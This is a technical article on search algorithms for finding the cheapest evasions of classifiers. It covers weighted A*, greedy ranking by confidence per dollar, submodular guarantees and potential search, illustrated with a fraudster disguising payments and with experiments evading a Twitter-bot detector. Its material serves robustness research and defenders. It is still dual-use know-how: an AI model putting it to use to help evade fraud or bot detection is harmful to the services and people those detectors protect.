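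Suppose the card in the example costs $8, which makes email and device together the cheapest evasion at $7. With w = 3, the queue after the first expansion holds the card with a score of 8, email with 2 + 3 × 3 = 11 and device with 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The search returns the card, which costs $1 more than the minimum. The guarantee alone implies only that the minimum is at least $8 / 3, or $2.67. The smallest unweighted score in the queue gives a better bound, because it never exceeds the minimum if the search reopens nodes when it finds a cheaper path to them. Here that score is email's, 2 + 3 = 5, so the minimum is at least $5. A defender who interrupts a long search can use the same bound.

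The factor w usually overstates the excess by a wide margin. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in a large experiment across many kinds of problems and heuristics, and developed a correction that often removes much of the error.

All of these guarantees require the heuristic h to be a lower bound on cost. The rule that Kireev and colleagues call A* uses target confidence as its heuristic, which is not a lower bound on cost, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

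### The Twitter-bot experiments

Kulynych and colleagues tested these methods on a logistic regression that separates bots from people. They used 1,289 human-labelled accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, 1,160 for training and 129 for testing. With 20 buckets per numeric feature, the detector reached 88% accuracy against a baseline of 65%, about as good as a more complex support vector machine (SVM). They then attacked the 41 test accounts that the detector classified as bots. Every change had the same cost, so the cheapest evasion was the one with the fewest changes.

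| | Target confidence 50% | Target confidence 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes in the cheapest evasion | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Fewer expansions by A* than by uniform-cost search | Up to 32 times | 2 to 31 times |
| Highest cost found by weighted A*, relative to the minimum | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Highest cost found by hill climbing, relative to the minimum | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Minimal cost relative to the continuous distance | Up to 26 times | Up to 486 times |

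About two changes are enough to disguise a typical bot, so the detector is fragile. Raising the required confidence to 75% made the searches take up to 100 times longer, as expected given how fast the number of possible accounts grows with each extra change.

The weights for A* were 2, 3, 5 and 10. A weight of 5 cut the runtime by three orders of magnitude, and in the basic attack every evasion still had minimal cost. Hill climbing, which used the A* score but kept only the best node, did about as well as a weight of 10, although it guarantees nothing. As a control, the researchers replaced the heuristic with random numbers between 0 and 2. This search was fast, but some of its evasions had 11 times the minimal cost, so the other fast methods did not do well just because low-cost evasions were easy to find.

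Still, this was an easy test for methods without a guarantee, because all changes had the same cost and a path of two or three edges offers few chances to choose wrongly. Uneven costs can mislead hill climbing even on a tiny graph. In the original three-feature example, it keeps email with a score of $5, discards the card with a score of $6, and ends up with email and device for $7.

Methods built for images measure security by continuous distance, which makes the detector look much weaker than it is. In continuous space, an attacker can make a fraction of a change, but a real attacker has to make a whole one even if the account lies almost on the boundary. The continuous distance is still useful as a heuristic for A*, which needs only a lower bound.

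The researchers used uniform-cost search for the version with dollar prices, in which the attacker could only buy tweets, replies, likes and retweets. The cheapest evasion cost $0.02 at a target confidence of 50% and $3.80 at 75%. Most bots that the detector had originally identified with more than about 80% confidence had no evasion even at the 50% target.

### Why some lower bounds saved no time

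Every change had the same cost, so Kulynych and colleagues could measure the edges with any norm without altering which evasions had the lowest cost. They compared three norms, each with its matching heuristic. The last column gives the average heuristic value as a number of changes.

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average heuristic | Heuristic in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
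| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

When the heuristic is smaller than the cost of one change, A* behaves almost like uniform-cost search. Any account two changes away then has a lower score than any account three changes away, so the search must finish each layer before it starts the next. It saves expansions only in the last layer, where evasions have a heuristic of zero, so the search selects them first. With L2 and L∞, the search expanded somewhat fewer nodes than uniform-cost search but took just as long, because computing the heuristic used up the time saved.

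The L∞ bound is so small because it assumes an attacker can shift all the columns slightly at the same cost as shifting one. The L1 bound is better but can still be improved. Moving a feature to the next bucket switches one column off and another on, which raises the raw score by the difference between their coefficients. The L1 formula assumes that each such move gains twice the largest coefficient in the model. The rate-based bound uses the largest gain any single move actually offers, so it is never lower than the L1 bound and is usually higher.

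### Non-linear models

For a non-linear model there is generally no formula for the distance to the boundary. Some methods compute it exactly or bound it from below, but Kulynych and colleagues noted that they take far longer than the linear formula and apply only to costs based on norms. A cheap substitute treats the model as linear around the current input and uses the gradient of the raw score in place of the coefficients:

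r(x) ≈ |s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖*

The gradient-based heuristic can overestimate the remaining distance. If the score is nearly flat at x but rises steeply a little further on, the gradient is small and the estimated distance is much too large. The heuristic is then not admissible, and A* is no longer guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion.

The researchers also tested A* on an SVM with a radial kernel, which also had 88% accuracy, and compared the results with the true minimum found by uniform-cost search. Every evasion that A* found had minimal cost, and A* needed significantly fewer expansions. But the gradients took so long to compute that A* was no faster unless the weight was above 2. The researchers also had to run uniform-cost search, which A* was meant to replace, to confirm that the evasions were minimal.

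An attacker can also search for an evasion of a linear model and hope that it fools the target model too. Kulynych and colleagues took the cheapest evasions of the logistic regression and submitted them to four other models trained on the same data.

| Model | Accuracy | Success at 50% confidence | Success at 75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | 80% | 49% | 84% |
| Smaller neural network | 83% | 38% | 95% |
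| Boosted decision trees | 87% | 74% | 95% |
| SVM with radial kernel | 88% | 73% | 100% |

The confidence levels refer to the logistic regression. The researchers suspect that the cheapest evasions often exploit a quirk of one model, while evasions with a safety margin resemble human accounts more closely and so fool more models. However, a proof that an evasion has minimal cost for one model does not transfer to another. An evasion that also fools the boosted trees gives an upper bound on their minimal adversarial cost, but a cheaper one may exist.

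### A* on image networks

In the same year, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) used A* to search for the smallest distance between an image and any version of it that a neural network misclassifies. The search moves on a grid, raising or lowering one pixel value at a time by a fixed step τ.

Their heuristic relies on Lipschitz constants. A class has a Lipschitz constant L if moving the image by a distance d never changes the network's confidence in that class by more than L · d. The heuristic is

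h(x) = (lead of the assigned class over the runner-up) / (largest sum of the two classes' Lipschitz constants)

The lead cannot disappear faster than this, so the heuristic never overestimates. As with points and dollars, it divides what is missing by the fastest possible rate of progress, but it also works for non-linear networks. The constants do not have to be exact, since values that are too high still give a valid, though weaker, bound.

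Wu and colleagues also bounded the error of the grid. If τ is small enough relative to the Lipschitz constants, the true minimum L2 distance is at most ½ · √n · τ below the minimum on the grid, where n is the number of pixel values. A handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 pixel values, so with τ = 0.01 the error is at most 0.14.

In practice, A* made little progress towards a proof. For one image of a 4, a randomised tree search found a misclassified version at a distance of 2.84, while A* had shown only that none existed within 0.012, so the two bounds differed by a factor of more than 200. A* also slowed from minutes per iteration to hours as its tree grew. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, and with the number of iterations fixed, allowing more of the image to change widened the gap between the bounds.

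The same search did much better as an attack without a guarantee. Wu and colleagues multiplied the heuristic by a constant, as in weighted A*, and counted the changed pixels. On MNIST, the search changed 6.11 pixels on average in about 4 seconds, compared with 7.07 pixels in 17 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it changed 2.86 pixels in 5 seconds, but a rival method, L0-TRE, did better, changing 2.62 pixels in a quarter of a second.

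### Exact methods for trees and neural networks

Uniform-cost search is still practical for small graphs, such as those in the phishing study from 2026. For larger problems, recent work mostly checks whether any evasion exists within a fixed limit on the size of the change. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this check is potentially much easier than finding the smallest change. Repeating the check with different limits can still find the minimum. If an evasion exists within a budget of $100, the next check uses $50, and halving the range 14 times in this way narrows the minimum cost to within a cent.

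Integer programming, logic solvers and methods that bound the input space directly can all answer both kinds of question exactly for decision trees. This takes a lot of computation, but according to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* it is generally possible, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks.

A tree ensemble also allows a lower bound for A*. Changing one feature affects only the trees that test it, and it can raise each tree's output by at most the difference between that tree's highest and lowest leaves. Summing these differences and dividing by the cost of the change gives the most it can raise the ensemble's output per unit of cost. The resulting bound is admissible but probably loose, since a real change rarely moves every affected tree from its lowest leaf to its highest.

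The usual exact method for neural networks is branch and bound. A fast but approximate verifier first tries to prove that no input within the limit changes the class. If it fails, the method splits the problem in two according to whether a particular neuron is active, and runs the verifier again on each half. The splits form a tree, and the order in which the method explores it affects how quickly it finds an evasion, if there is one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) studies this order. Some verification problems need no splitting, so the study adjusted the limit for each image until the tree had more than one node.

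If no evasion exists, a good search order helps less, because the method must reach a proof on every path of the tree. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the task as finding the point on each path where the verifier's proofs begin to succeed. Standard branch and bound checks the nodes on a path one by one until it reaches that point, which the paper identifies as a source of inefficiency.

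## Why rank changes by confidence gained per unit of cost?

An attacker with a budget needs an evasion that is cheap enough, and can do without a proof that nothing cheaper exists. Universal Greedy, the attack that Kireev and colleagues designed for this purpose, ranks each possible change by the target confidence it adds per unit of cost:

(p(t) − p(v)) / c(v, t)

Here v is the current input and t is the same input after one more change. The search makes the top-ranked change, drops the alternatives and repeats the calculation from the new input. It stops when the input evades the classifier or when no remaining change fits the budget. If there are 28 features with one alternative value each, and the search never undoes a change, it needs at most about 400 queries instead of 268 million.

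The published algorithm doesn't stop when every remaining change lowers the target confidence. It takes the change with the highest ratio of confidence gained to cost, and when confidence falls, a higher cost brings that ratio closer to zero, so expensive changes rank higher. Losing 0.02 for $20 gives a ratio of -0.001 per dollar, while losing 0.01 for $0.10 gives -0.1, so the search would choose the $20 change even though it loses more confidence. An implementation of this search should handle losses separately from gains.

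Kireev and colleagues compared the rule with a simpler one, Basic Greedy, which divides the total target confidence by the cost:

p(t) / c(x, t)

The paper writes the cost as c(s, t) without defining s, which is presumably the starting input. Basic Greedy's weakness is that it counts confidence the input already had. The fraudulent payment in the three-feature example starts with a target confidence of 0.076. Suppose the fraudster can also edit a field that the detector ignores, for $0.10. Basic Greedy scores this useless edit at 0.76 per dollar, far above the 0.083 for changing the card, whereas Universal Greedy scores it at zero. In the experiments, though, the two rules often produced similar results.

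### Spending a budget

Ranking by gain per unit of cost comes from the knapsack problem, in which a buyer with a fixed budget wants the most valuable set of items. If the items are divisible, the best plan is to buy them in order of value per dollar and take a fraction of the last one. This is why Lowd and Meek's attacker needed to change only one feature when the classifier was linear and the features continuous. The problem is harder when items can't be divided, because an early purchase can leave too little money for a better one.

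In the knapsack problem, an item is worth the same whatever else the buyer has. Submodular functions allow its value to shrink. Suppose a detector counts warning flags, and a new email address clears flags A, B and C while a new phone number clears C and D. The phone number clears two flags by itself but only one after the email address. A function f is submodular if this kind of diminishing return always holds, so that for every set of changes S contained in a larger set T, and every change v outside T,

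f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

It is monotone if an extra change never lowers f.

If all changes have the same cost and the attacker can make k of them, always choosing the change with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a monotone submodular function that starts at zero. Let M be the value of the best set of k changes, and let the gap be the difference between M and the current value. Adding the whole best set to the current one would raise the value to at least M. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of its k changes alone sum to at least the gap, so the largest available gain closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · M, which is less than M/e.

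With unequal prices, ranking by gain per dollar has no such guarantee. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-item example, adapted here to dollars. A fraudster has $100. A new card adds 100 points for $100, and a new email address adds 2 points for $1. The search buys the email address first because it has the better rate, and can then no longer afford the card. It ends with 2% of the points it could have had. If the email address instead adds 0.02 points for $0.01, the share falls to 0.02%, and shrinking its price and gain further can bring the share arbitrarily close to zero.

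The repair is to compare the ratio rule's result with the most valuable single item that fits the budget, and keep whichever is better. In *Maximising Real-Valued Submodular Functions*, Wolsey (1982) proved that an adapted greedy method always reaches at least 35% of the best possible value on this kind of problem. Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999) studied budgeted maximum coverage, of which the warning flags are an example, and gave two guarantees for the repaired rule, 31.6% and 39.3%. Many later papers repeated the 39.3% figure, but its proof had a gap. Tang and colleagues closed the gap and raised the guarantee to 40.5%.

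Kireev and colleagues cite Wolsey's work and that of Khuller, Moss and Naor as inspiration, but Universal Greedy omits the step that compares the greedy result with the best single change. It therefore has no constant-factor guarantee, even for a classifier whose score is submodular. Adding the comparison would require no extra queries, because the first expansion already scores each change individually.

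The repair matters more when single items cost a large share of the budget. Tang and colleagues show that if the ratio rule has spent C of a budget b when it first has to reject an item from the best set for lack of money, it has already reached at least 1 − exp(−C/b) of the best value. When no item costs more than a tenth of the budget, C is more than 0.9 · b and the guarantee is at least 59%. With a $30 budget and a $20 payment card, the guarantee can be as low as 28%.

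Even the repaired rule can miss an evasion. In an example adapted from Tang and colleagues, a fraudster has $20 and needs 20 points. Two changes add 10 points for $10 each, so buying both would be exactly enough. A third adds 11 points for $10.50, which makes it both the best single change and the one with the best rate. After buying it, the fraudster cannot afford either of the others and is stuck at 11 points. Khuller, Moss and Naor's second method avoids this by running the ratio rule from many small starting sets, which restores the 63% guarantee. But the number of evaluations grows with the fifth power of the number of changes instead of the square. For 28 changes, that is about 17 million evaluations instead of 784, ignoring constant factors.

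These percentages describe the score, but an attack succeeds only if it crosses the threshold. A set of changes that achieves 40.5% of the highest score possible within the budget may therefore be worthless to a fraudster.

### Reaching a threshold

The attacker's problem is closer to a second one, in which the buyer wants to reach a target value at the lowest cost. Golovin and Krause (2011) credit Wolsey with showing, also in 1982, that a greedy rule finds a set of near-minimal cost for this problem. The rule again takes the largest gain per dollar, but counts only gain up to the target.

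A short argument gives a version of the guarantee when the score comes in whole points. Suppose r points are still missing and the cheapest evasion costs m. The changes in that evasion would together supply the missing points for at most m dollars, so at least one of them must offer r/m points per dollar or more. The greedy choice has at least as good a rate, so each point it adds costs at most m/r. As r falls from its initial value N to 1, the total comes to at most

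m · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For N = 10 this is 2.93 times the minimum. Wolsey's own bound is tighter because it depends on the largest gain from a single change instead of the total number of points needed. algnotes' *Set Cover / Wolsey's generalization* explains that this result requires a function with whole-number values and that the bounds for other functions are weaker. Classifier scores are rarely whole numbers, so the weaker bounds usually apply to them.

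Universal Greedy doesn't cap the gain at the threshold, so it also counts confidence the attacker doesn't need. Suppose the target confidence is 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5. One change raises it to 0.51 for $1, a gain of 0.06 per dollar. Another raises it to 0.95 for $8, a gain of 0.0625 per dollar. The search picks the $8 change, although the $1 change would have been enough. An attacker who wants a safety margin may not mind, but raising the threshold is a more direct way to get one.

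### The same payment, scored two ways

In the three-feature example, a payment needs 10 points to pass. Changing the email address adds 4 points for $2, changing the device adds 6 for $5, and changing the card adds 10 for $6. If the attacker ranks changes by raw points per dollar, the email address comes first at 2.0, followed by the card at 1.67 and the device at 1.2. With only the email address changed, the payment has 4 points and still fails. The search then adds the card, which ranks next, and returns an evasion that costs $8.

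A budget of $7.50 rules out that combination. After the email address, the search can afford only the device, so it returns an evasion for $7, and the smaller budget makes the attack cheaper. With $6.50, the search buys the email address, cannot afford anything else and fails, even though the card alone would be enough and costs $6. Comparing the result with the best single change fixes this failure. Testing each input as soon as it is generated also fixes it, because the card is among the first three inputs. Capping the points at the threshold also helps when there is no budget. After the email address only 6 points are missing, so the card's capped rate is 1.0, the device comes first with 1.2, and the search returns the $7 evasion.

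Universal Greedy ranks by target confidence instead, and the order changes:

| First change | Points per dollar | Gain in target confidence | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2.00 | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| Device | 1.20 | 0.193 | 0.039 |
| Card | 1.67 | 0.424 | 0.071 |

The card now comes first and evades the detector immediately. With any budget of $6 or more, the search returns the cheapest evasion, which costs $6. Basic Greedy also uses target confidence, but it starts with the email address and gets the same results as ranking by raw points.

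| Budget | Raw points per dollar | Universal Greedy | Basic Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | $6 | $8 |
| $7.50 | $7 | $6 | $7 |
| $6.50 | Fails | $6 | Fails |

The detector is the same in every column, and its decisions depend only on whether the payment has 10 points, on either scale. The curve that converts points to confidence gets steeper up to 0.5, so adding ten points at once raises confidence four times as much as adding the first four. Ranking by confidence therefore favours large changes below the threshold.

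Ranking changes by confidence gained per dollar can also make an attack more expensive. Suppose the fraudster can make ten small changes worth 1 point each for $0.50 apiece, or change the card, which gives 10 points for $10. Each small change gives 2 points per dollar and the card gives 1, so a search that ranks by points makes all ten small changes and pays $5, the minimum. The first small change gains 0.039 in confidence per dollar and the card gains 0.042, so a search that ranks by confidence picks the card and pays twice the minimum.

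An attacker who sees the confidence p of a logistic model can use either confidence or the raw score without extra queries, because ln(p / (1 − p)) recovers the raw score. Running the search on both scales and keeping the lower-cost evasion is a sensible precaution.

### When do classifiers have diminishing returns?

Raw points in the example add up, so they are submodular, and they remain so when capped at 10. The same is true of logistic regression and naive Bayes when each feature has one alternative value and the attacker counts only changes that help. If a feature has several alternatives, the attacker can choose only one, and the basic theory of separate items does not include this restriction.

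Target confidence does not have diminishing returns, even in this simple case. Changing the device raises confidence by 0.19 on the original payment, but by 0.32 once the email address has changed. Returns diminish only above a confidence of 0.5, where the attacker has already succeeded. Universal Greedy therefore ranks changes by a quantity that lacks the diminishing returns the guarantees depend on.

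Some neural networks might still have it before this final conversion. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, studied attacks that replace a limited number of words or sentences. They define the value of a set of positions as the highest target-class output that any replacements at those positions can produce. This makes the function monotone by definition, since the attacker can always leave a position as it was. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but greedy search has the 63% guarantee if the function is submodular. Lei and colleagues state two cases in which they say it is:

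- A convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no replacement may lower a filter's response. The network also has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax, the step that turns raw scores into confidences.
- A recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries a hidden state from one to the next. The state must be a single number, the weights on the state and the output must be positive, and the activation function must never decrease and never get steeper.

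The conditions for the convolutional network are not sufficient when a window covers more than one word. For example, a network might have one filter and two windows of two words each. The second window's response is fixed at 1.5, while the first window's response starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each replaced word. Replacing either word alone leaves the highest response at 1.5, but replacing both raises it to 2. The second replacement therefore adds nothing by itself but adds 0.5 after the first, so the returns increase.

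The second case holds, but practical recurrent networks have many hidden units. Lei and colleagues tested one with 512 hidden units, as well as a convolutional network with dropout. On the convolutional network, when up to 20% of the words in a news article could be replaced, changing one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of articles. A search that used gradients to pick five words and then tried combinations of replacements succeeded on 45.4%, in about a fifth of the time. Lei and colleagues attribute this partly to dropout, whose random noise can hide the small gain from changing a single word. Interactions between words could have the same effect.

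Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, considered strict submodularity unrealistic for ordinary classifiers and asked what happens without it. They use the submodularity ratio γ, which is the smallest value of

(sum of the gains from each change alone) / (gain from making all of them together)

over the relevant starting points and groups of changes. A ratio of 1 or more means that the function is submodular. Below that, greedy search with equal prices still reaches at least 1 − exp(−γ) of the best value. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on γ for differentiable classifiers. The limit is higher when the classifier's output curves less sharply, so a smoother classifier is easier to attack with a greedy search.

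The three-feature example shows how quickly the guarantee can weaken. Changing the email address and the device separately adds 0.107 and 0.193 to the target confidence, but changing both adds 0.424. The ratio of the summed separate gains to the joint gain is 0.71, which lowers the guarantee from 63% to 51%. Removing the division by 4 from the confidence formula makes the detector's confidence scores more extreme. It still blocks the same payments, but the ratio drops to 0.04 and the guarantee to 4%.

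Wang and colleagues also tested how forcing a classifier to be submodular affects its accuracy and how easily it can be attacked. They trained recurrent networks on records of computer intrusions and on medical records, with and without requiring the weights to be positive. The requirement reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 88.7% on the intrusion data but by only 0.3 percentage points on the medical data. The submodular networks were also easier to attack. With a fast gradient-guided search that considered ten candidates per step, evading the submodular intrusion classifier took 1.01 changes on average, compared with 1.52 for the ordinary network.

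A full greedy search succeeded on every network, submodular or not. But it needed only 1.0 to 1.2 changes on average, and if one change is enough, a search that tries each possible change will find it whether or not the function is submodular. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks that need a combination of changes.

Decision trees fall outside Wang and colleagues' theorem because their output changes in jumps. If each tree in an ensemble tests only one feature, the raw score is a sum of separate contributions, so the features don't interact. Deeper trees can require several changes at once. Suppose a tree blocks a payment unless both the device and the card are familiar. Changing either one alone leaves the score the same, so the submodularity ratio and the guarantee are both zero. Universal Greedy ranks each change equal to editing a field that the detector ignores,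 and below any change that raises the score even slightly. With a beam size of one, it drops the payment with the changed device as soon as another change ranks higher, while a wider beam might keep that payment long enough to try changing the card too.

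## What does potential search do with a fixed budget?

Potential search includes the attacker's budget in its scoring rule, so the node it expands next can depend on how much money is left. Universal Greedy uses the budget only to discard inputs that cost too much, and it ranks the remaining changes in the same order whether the attacker has $10 or $10,000.

### Any solution within the budget

*Potential Search* (Stern, Puzis and Felner, 2011) presents an algorithm for bounded-cost search, where the task is to find any solution that costs at most C, as fast as possible. A solution that costs far less than C is no better than one that costs exactly C. An attacker with a fixed budget ε faces the same problem, with C = ε.

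A* can determine whether an evasion fits within a budget C by finding the cheapest one and comparing its cost with C, but most of that work goes into ruling out cheaper alternatives, which an attacker with enough money doesn't need to do. Weighted A* skips some of this work, but its weight w only limits the cost to a multiple of the minimum, which the attacker doesn't know. With a budget of $100, w should be close to 1 if the cheapest evasion costs $95, and can be much larger if it costs $10. Either algorithm can discard nodes that exceed the budget, but neither uses C to choose among the rest.

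Stern and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 120 and two waiting nodes, a and b.

| Node | Spent so far | Estimated to go | A* score | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 3 | 103 | 20 |
| b | 10 | 90 | 100 | 110 |

A* expands b because its estimated total is lower. For an attacker who can spend 120, a is the better choice. The true remaining cost from a could be more than six times the estimate and still fit the budget, whereas b exceeds the budget if the estimate is too low by a little over a fifth.

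Weighted A* with w = 2 also expands a, which scores 106 against 190 for b. But it would still expand a with a budget of 103, even though a would then fit only if its estimate were exactly right and b would have slightly more room for error.

### From a probability to a scoring rule

The potential of a node n is the probability that it leads to a solution within the budget:

Pr(W(n) + h\*(n) ≤ C)

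Here W(n) is the cost of the path to n, and h\*(n) is the true remaining cost. Potential search expands the node with the highest potential. Nobody knows h\* during the search, so Stern and colleagues make an assumption about how the heuristic h errs. Suppose the true remaining cost is the heuristic times a random factor X, drawn independently from the same distribution for every node:

h\*(n) = X · h(n)

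The potential is then

Pr(W(n) + X · h(n) ≤ C) = Pr(X ≤ (C − W(n)) / h(n))

A larger value of (C − W) / h can never lower this probability, whatever the distribution of X. The search can therefore rank nodes by potential without calculating a single probability. Since best-first search expands the lowest score first, the rule turns the ratio upside down:

score(n) = h(n) / (C − W(n))

In the example with a budget of 120, a scores 3/20 = 0.15 and b scores 90/110 = 0.82, so the search expands a.

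The order in which potential search expands nodes depends on the assumption that the heuristic's error is multiplicative. If the error is instead a random amount added to the estimate, h\* = h + X, the potential becomes Pr(X ≤ C − W − h). Because C is the same for all nodes, the node with the lowest W + h has the highest potential, which gives the same order as A\*. A budget therefore changes the order only if long estimates are less reliable than short ones, as on a road map, where a longer straight line usually crosses more obstacles.

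Another research group reached the same rule while trying to avoid choosing a weight for weighted A*. The two groups published their work together in *Potential-based bounded-cost search and Anytime Non-Parametric A∗* (Stern, Felner and colleagues, 2014). The ratio (C − W) / h is the largest weight w at which a node's weighted A* score, W + w · h, stays within the budget. In the example, that weight is 6.67 for a and 1.22 for b. Potential search therefore behaves like weighted A* with the weight reset before every expansion to the highest value the budget allows.

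### Large budgets and the units of h

When C is very large, C − W is almost the same for every node, and the order depends on h alone. Potential search then becomes greedy best-first search. Thayer, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates*, make this visible by writing the score as

h(n) / (1 − W(n)/C)

This is the original score multiplied by C, which leaves the order unchanged. As C grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the search becomes greedier. That is reasonable, since an attacker with an unlimited budget has no reason to prefer a cheap path.

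Multiplying h by a constant multiplies every score by that constant, so the order stays the same. The heuristic therefore doesn't have to be in dollars, and an attacker can use the number of points still missing. A*, by contrast, needs h in the same unit as the money already spent because it adds the two.

If h is a lower bound in dollars, the search can discard any node with W + h > C. With any other heuristic, it can discard a node only when the money already spent exceeds the budget (W > C).

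### The 15-puzzle test

Stern and colleagues tested the rule on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame until they are in order. Each move costs 1, and the heuristic adds up how far each tile is from its place. To check the error model, they solved 50 puzzles optimally and compared the heuristic with the true remaining cost at 2,507 positions. A straight line with a slope of 1.34 fitted well, so they used the multiplicative rule.

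They then set the same budget for 75 random puzzles and measured expansions as a percentage of the number A* needed to find the optimal solution. They compared potential search mainly with versions of weighted A* that kept searching until they found a solution within the budget.

| Budget C | Potential search | Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | Weighted A*, w = 2 | Weighted A*, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
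| 55 | 23% | 14% | 29% | 68% |
| 60 | 12% | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| 70 | 3% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| 90 | 1% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

At the two tightest budgets, potential search did worse than optimistic search, another relative of weighted A*, which did best with 13% and 11%. No other algorithm beat potential search at budgets of 65 or more. In a rerun on 100 puzzles for the 2014 paper, where the average optimal solution took 52 moves, potential search again did worse at a budget of 55, with 36% against 21% for weighted A* with w = 1.5. A budget that close to the minimum leaves little room for error, so the more cautious A* order is probably better.

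Potential search's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a weight w, though it doesn't always expand the fewest nodes. In tests where each puzzle's budget was a multiple of its own optimum, weighted A* with w = 1.5 expanded about 125,000 nodes at both 1.2 and 1.9 times the optimum, because its first solution already fitted the smaller budget. Potential search expanded about 79,000 nodes at 1.2 times and 10,600 at 1.9 times. With w = 3, weighted A* expanded fewer nodes than potential search at 1.6 times the optimum (11,800 against 17,100), but nearly 700,000 at 1.2 times.

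Results elsewhere also depended on how tight the budget was. For a simulated robot arm with six joints, potential search took 2,764 seconds at a budget of 61 moves, and a rival based on weighted A* took 647. At a budget of 63 moves, potential search took 36 seconds and the rival took 95.

Potential search helped only slightly in the test that most resembles choosing feature changes. The task was to pick 20 nodes of a 600-node network, one at a time, so that as many shortest paths as possible run through them. Potential search took 329 seconds to reach the easiest target, while a simple depth-first search with pruning took 347. For the hardest target, depth-first search was faster, taking 1,117 seconds while potential search took 1,194.

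### When the budget is too small

If no solution fits the budget, a good scoring rule can't save much work. Thayer and colleagues point out that any such search must expand every node with W + h ≤ C before it can conclude that no solution fits. In their experiments, very small and very large budgets were easy, and the hardest were near the minimum cost. A defender trying to prove that a classifier withstands a given budget should expect the same pattern, and will gain more from a tighter lower bound on the remaining cost than from a better search order.

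Potential search can also look for the minimum-cost evasion. Each time it finds a solution, it lowers C to just below that solution's cost and continues until no cheaper solution remains. If h is admissible, the search can also bound the minimum at any point with little extra computation. With C set to the current solution's cost, that solution costs at most the highest (C − W) / h in the queue times the minimum. If the best evasion so far costs $50 and the highest ratio is 2, no evasion costs less than $25. This bound requires an unlimited queue and a heuristic in the same unit as the cost.

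### The effort still to come

Potential measures how likely a node is to lead to an acceptable solution, but not how long it will take to get there. Thayer and colleagues give the example of two nodes, one with a potential of 0.90 that is ten steps from a solution and one with a potential of 0.89 that is one step away. Potential search expands the more distant node, even though the task is to finish quickly.

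A perfect heuristic doesn't solve this. In another of their examples, adapted here to dollars, a fraudster with a budget C of at least $20 can evade a detector with two changes at $10 each or seven changes at $1 each. After one change, the expensive route scores 10/(C − 10) and the cheap one scores 6/(C − 1), which is always lower. The search therefore takes the seven-step route. That saves $13, but the goal in bounded-cost search is only to stay within budget, and each extra expansion may take dozens of queries.

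Thayer and colleagues proposed Bounded-Cost Explicit Estimation Search (BEES), which also estimates the number of steps left. Among the nodes whose estimated total cost fits the budget, it expands the one with the fewest estimated steps left. If no node seems to fit, it expands nodes in A* order. A variant called BEEPS uses potential search instead of A* order in that case.

On the ordinary 15-puzzle, every move costs the same, so a solution's cost is equivalent to its number of steps. The new algorithms, BEES and BEEPS, roughly tied with potential search there. In a second version of the puzzle, moving a tile costs 1 divided by its number, so moving tile 15 costs a fifteenth as much as moving tile 1. BEES and BEEPS were more than 10,000 times faster than potential search on this version at many budgets. Part of this gain came from more accurate cost estimates, since potential search with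 the same estimates was already about 100 times faster than the original. The rest came from counting steps directly.

Changes usually have unequal costs in cost-weighted attacks, so the objection applies to them. The gain is probably smaller than in the 15-puzzle, though. A typical 15-puzzle takes about 50 moves, while the lowest-cost disguises for the Twitter bots of Kulynych and colleagues took two to four changes on average, so there is much less effort to save. Step counts should matter more in attacks that need long sequences of small edits, such as inserting dummy packets into web traffic.

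Unequal costs don't always put potential search at a disadvantage. In *Dynamic Potential Search*, Gilon, Felner and Stern (2016) adapted it to look for solutions within a given factor of the minimum cost and compared it with the algorithm on which BEES is based. In a task where a robot moves containers around a dock, actions have different costs, yet the potential-based search expanded as few as about a third as many nodes. It did much worse than the other algorithm on the puzzle with inverse costs. They also plotted true cost against the heuristic and found that the dock task fitted the multiplicative error model, with true costs more widely spread at larger estimates, while the inverse-cost puzzle did not.

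A later algorithm combines effort and probability in one score. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2021), in *Bounded-cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty*, rank each node by T/p, where T is the estimated effort of searching below it and p is the probability of finding a solution there within the budget. Suppose the search can try node n and, if that fails, node m. The expected effort is T(n) + (1 − p(n)) · T(m). Trying m first gives T(m) + (1 − p(m)) · T(n). The first expression is smaller exactly when

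T(n) / p(n) < T(m) / p(m)

This assumes the two attempts are independent and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. With the numbers from Thayer and colleagues, the node one step away scores 1/0.89 = 1.1 and the node ten steps away scores 10/0.90 = 11.1, so the nearby node comes first.

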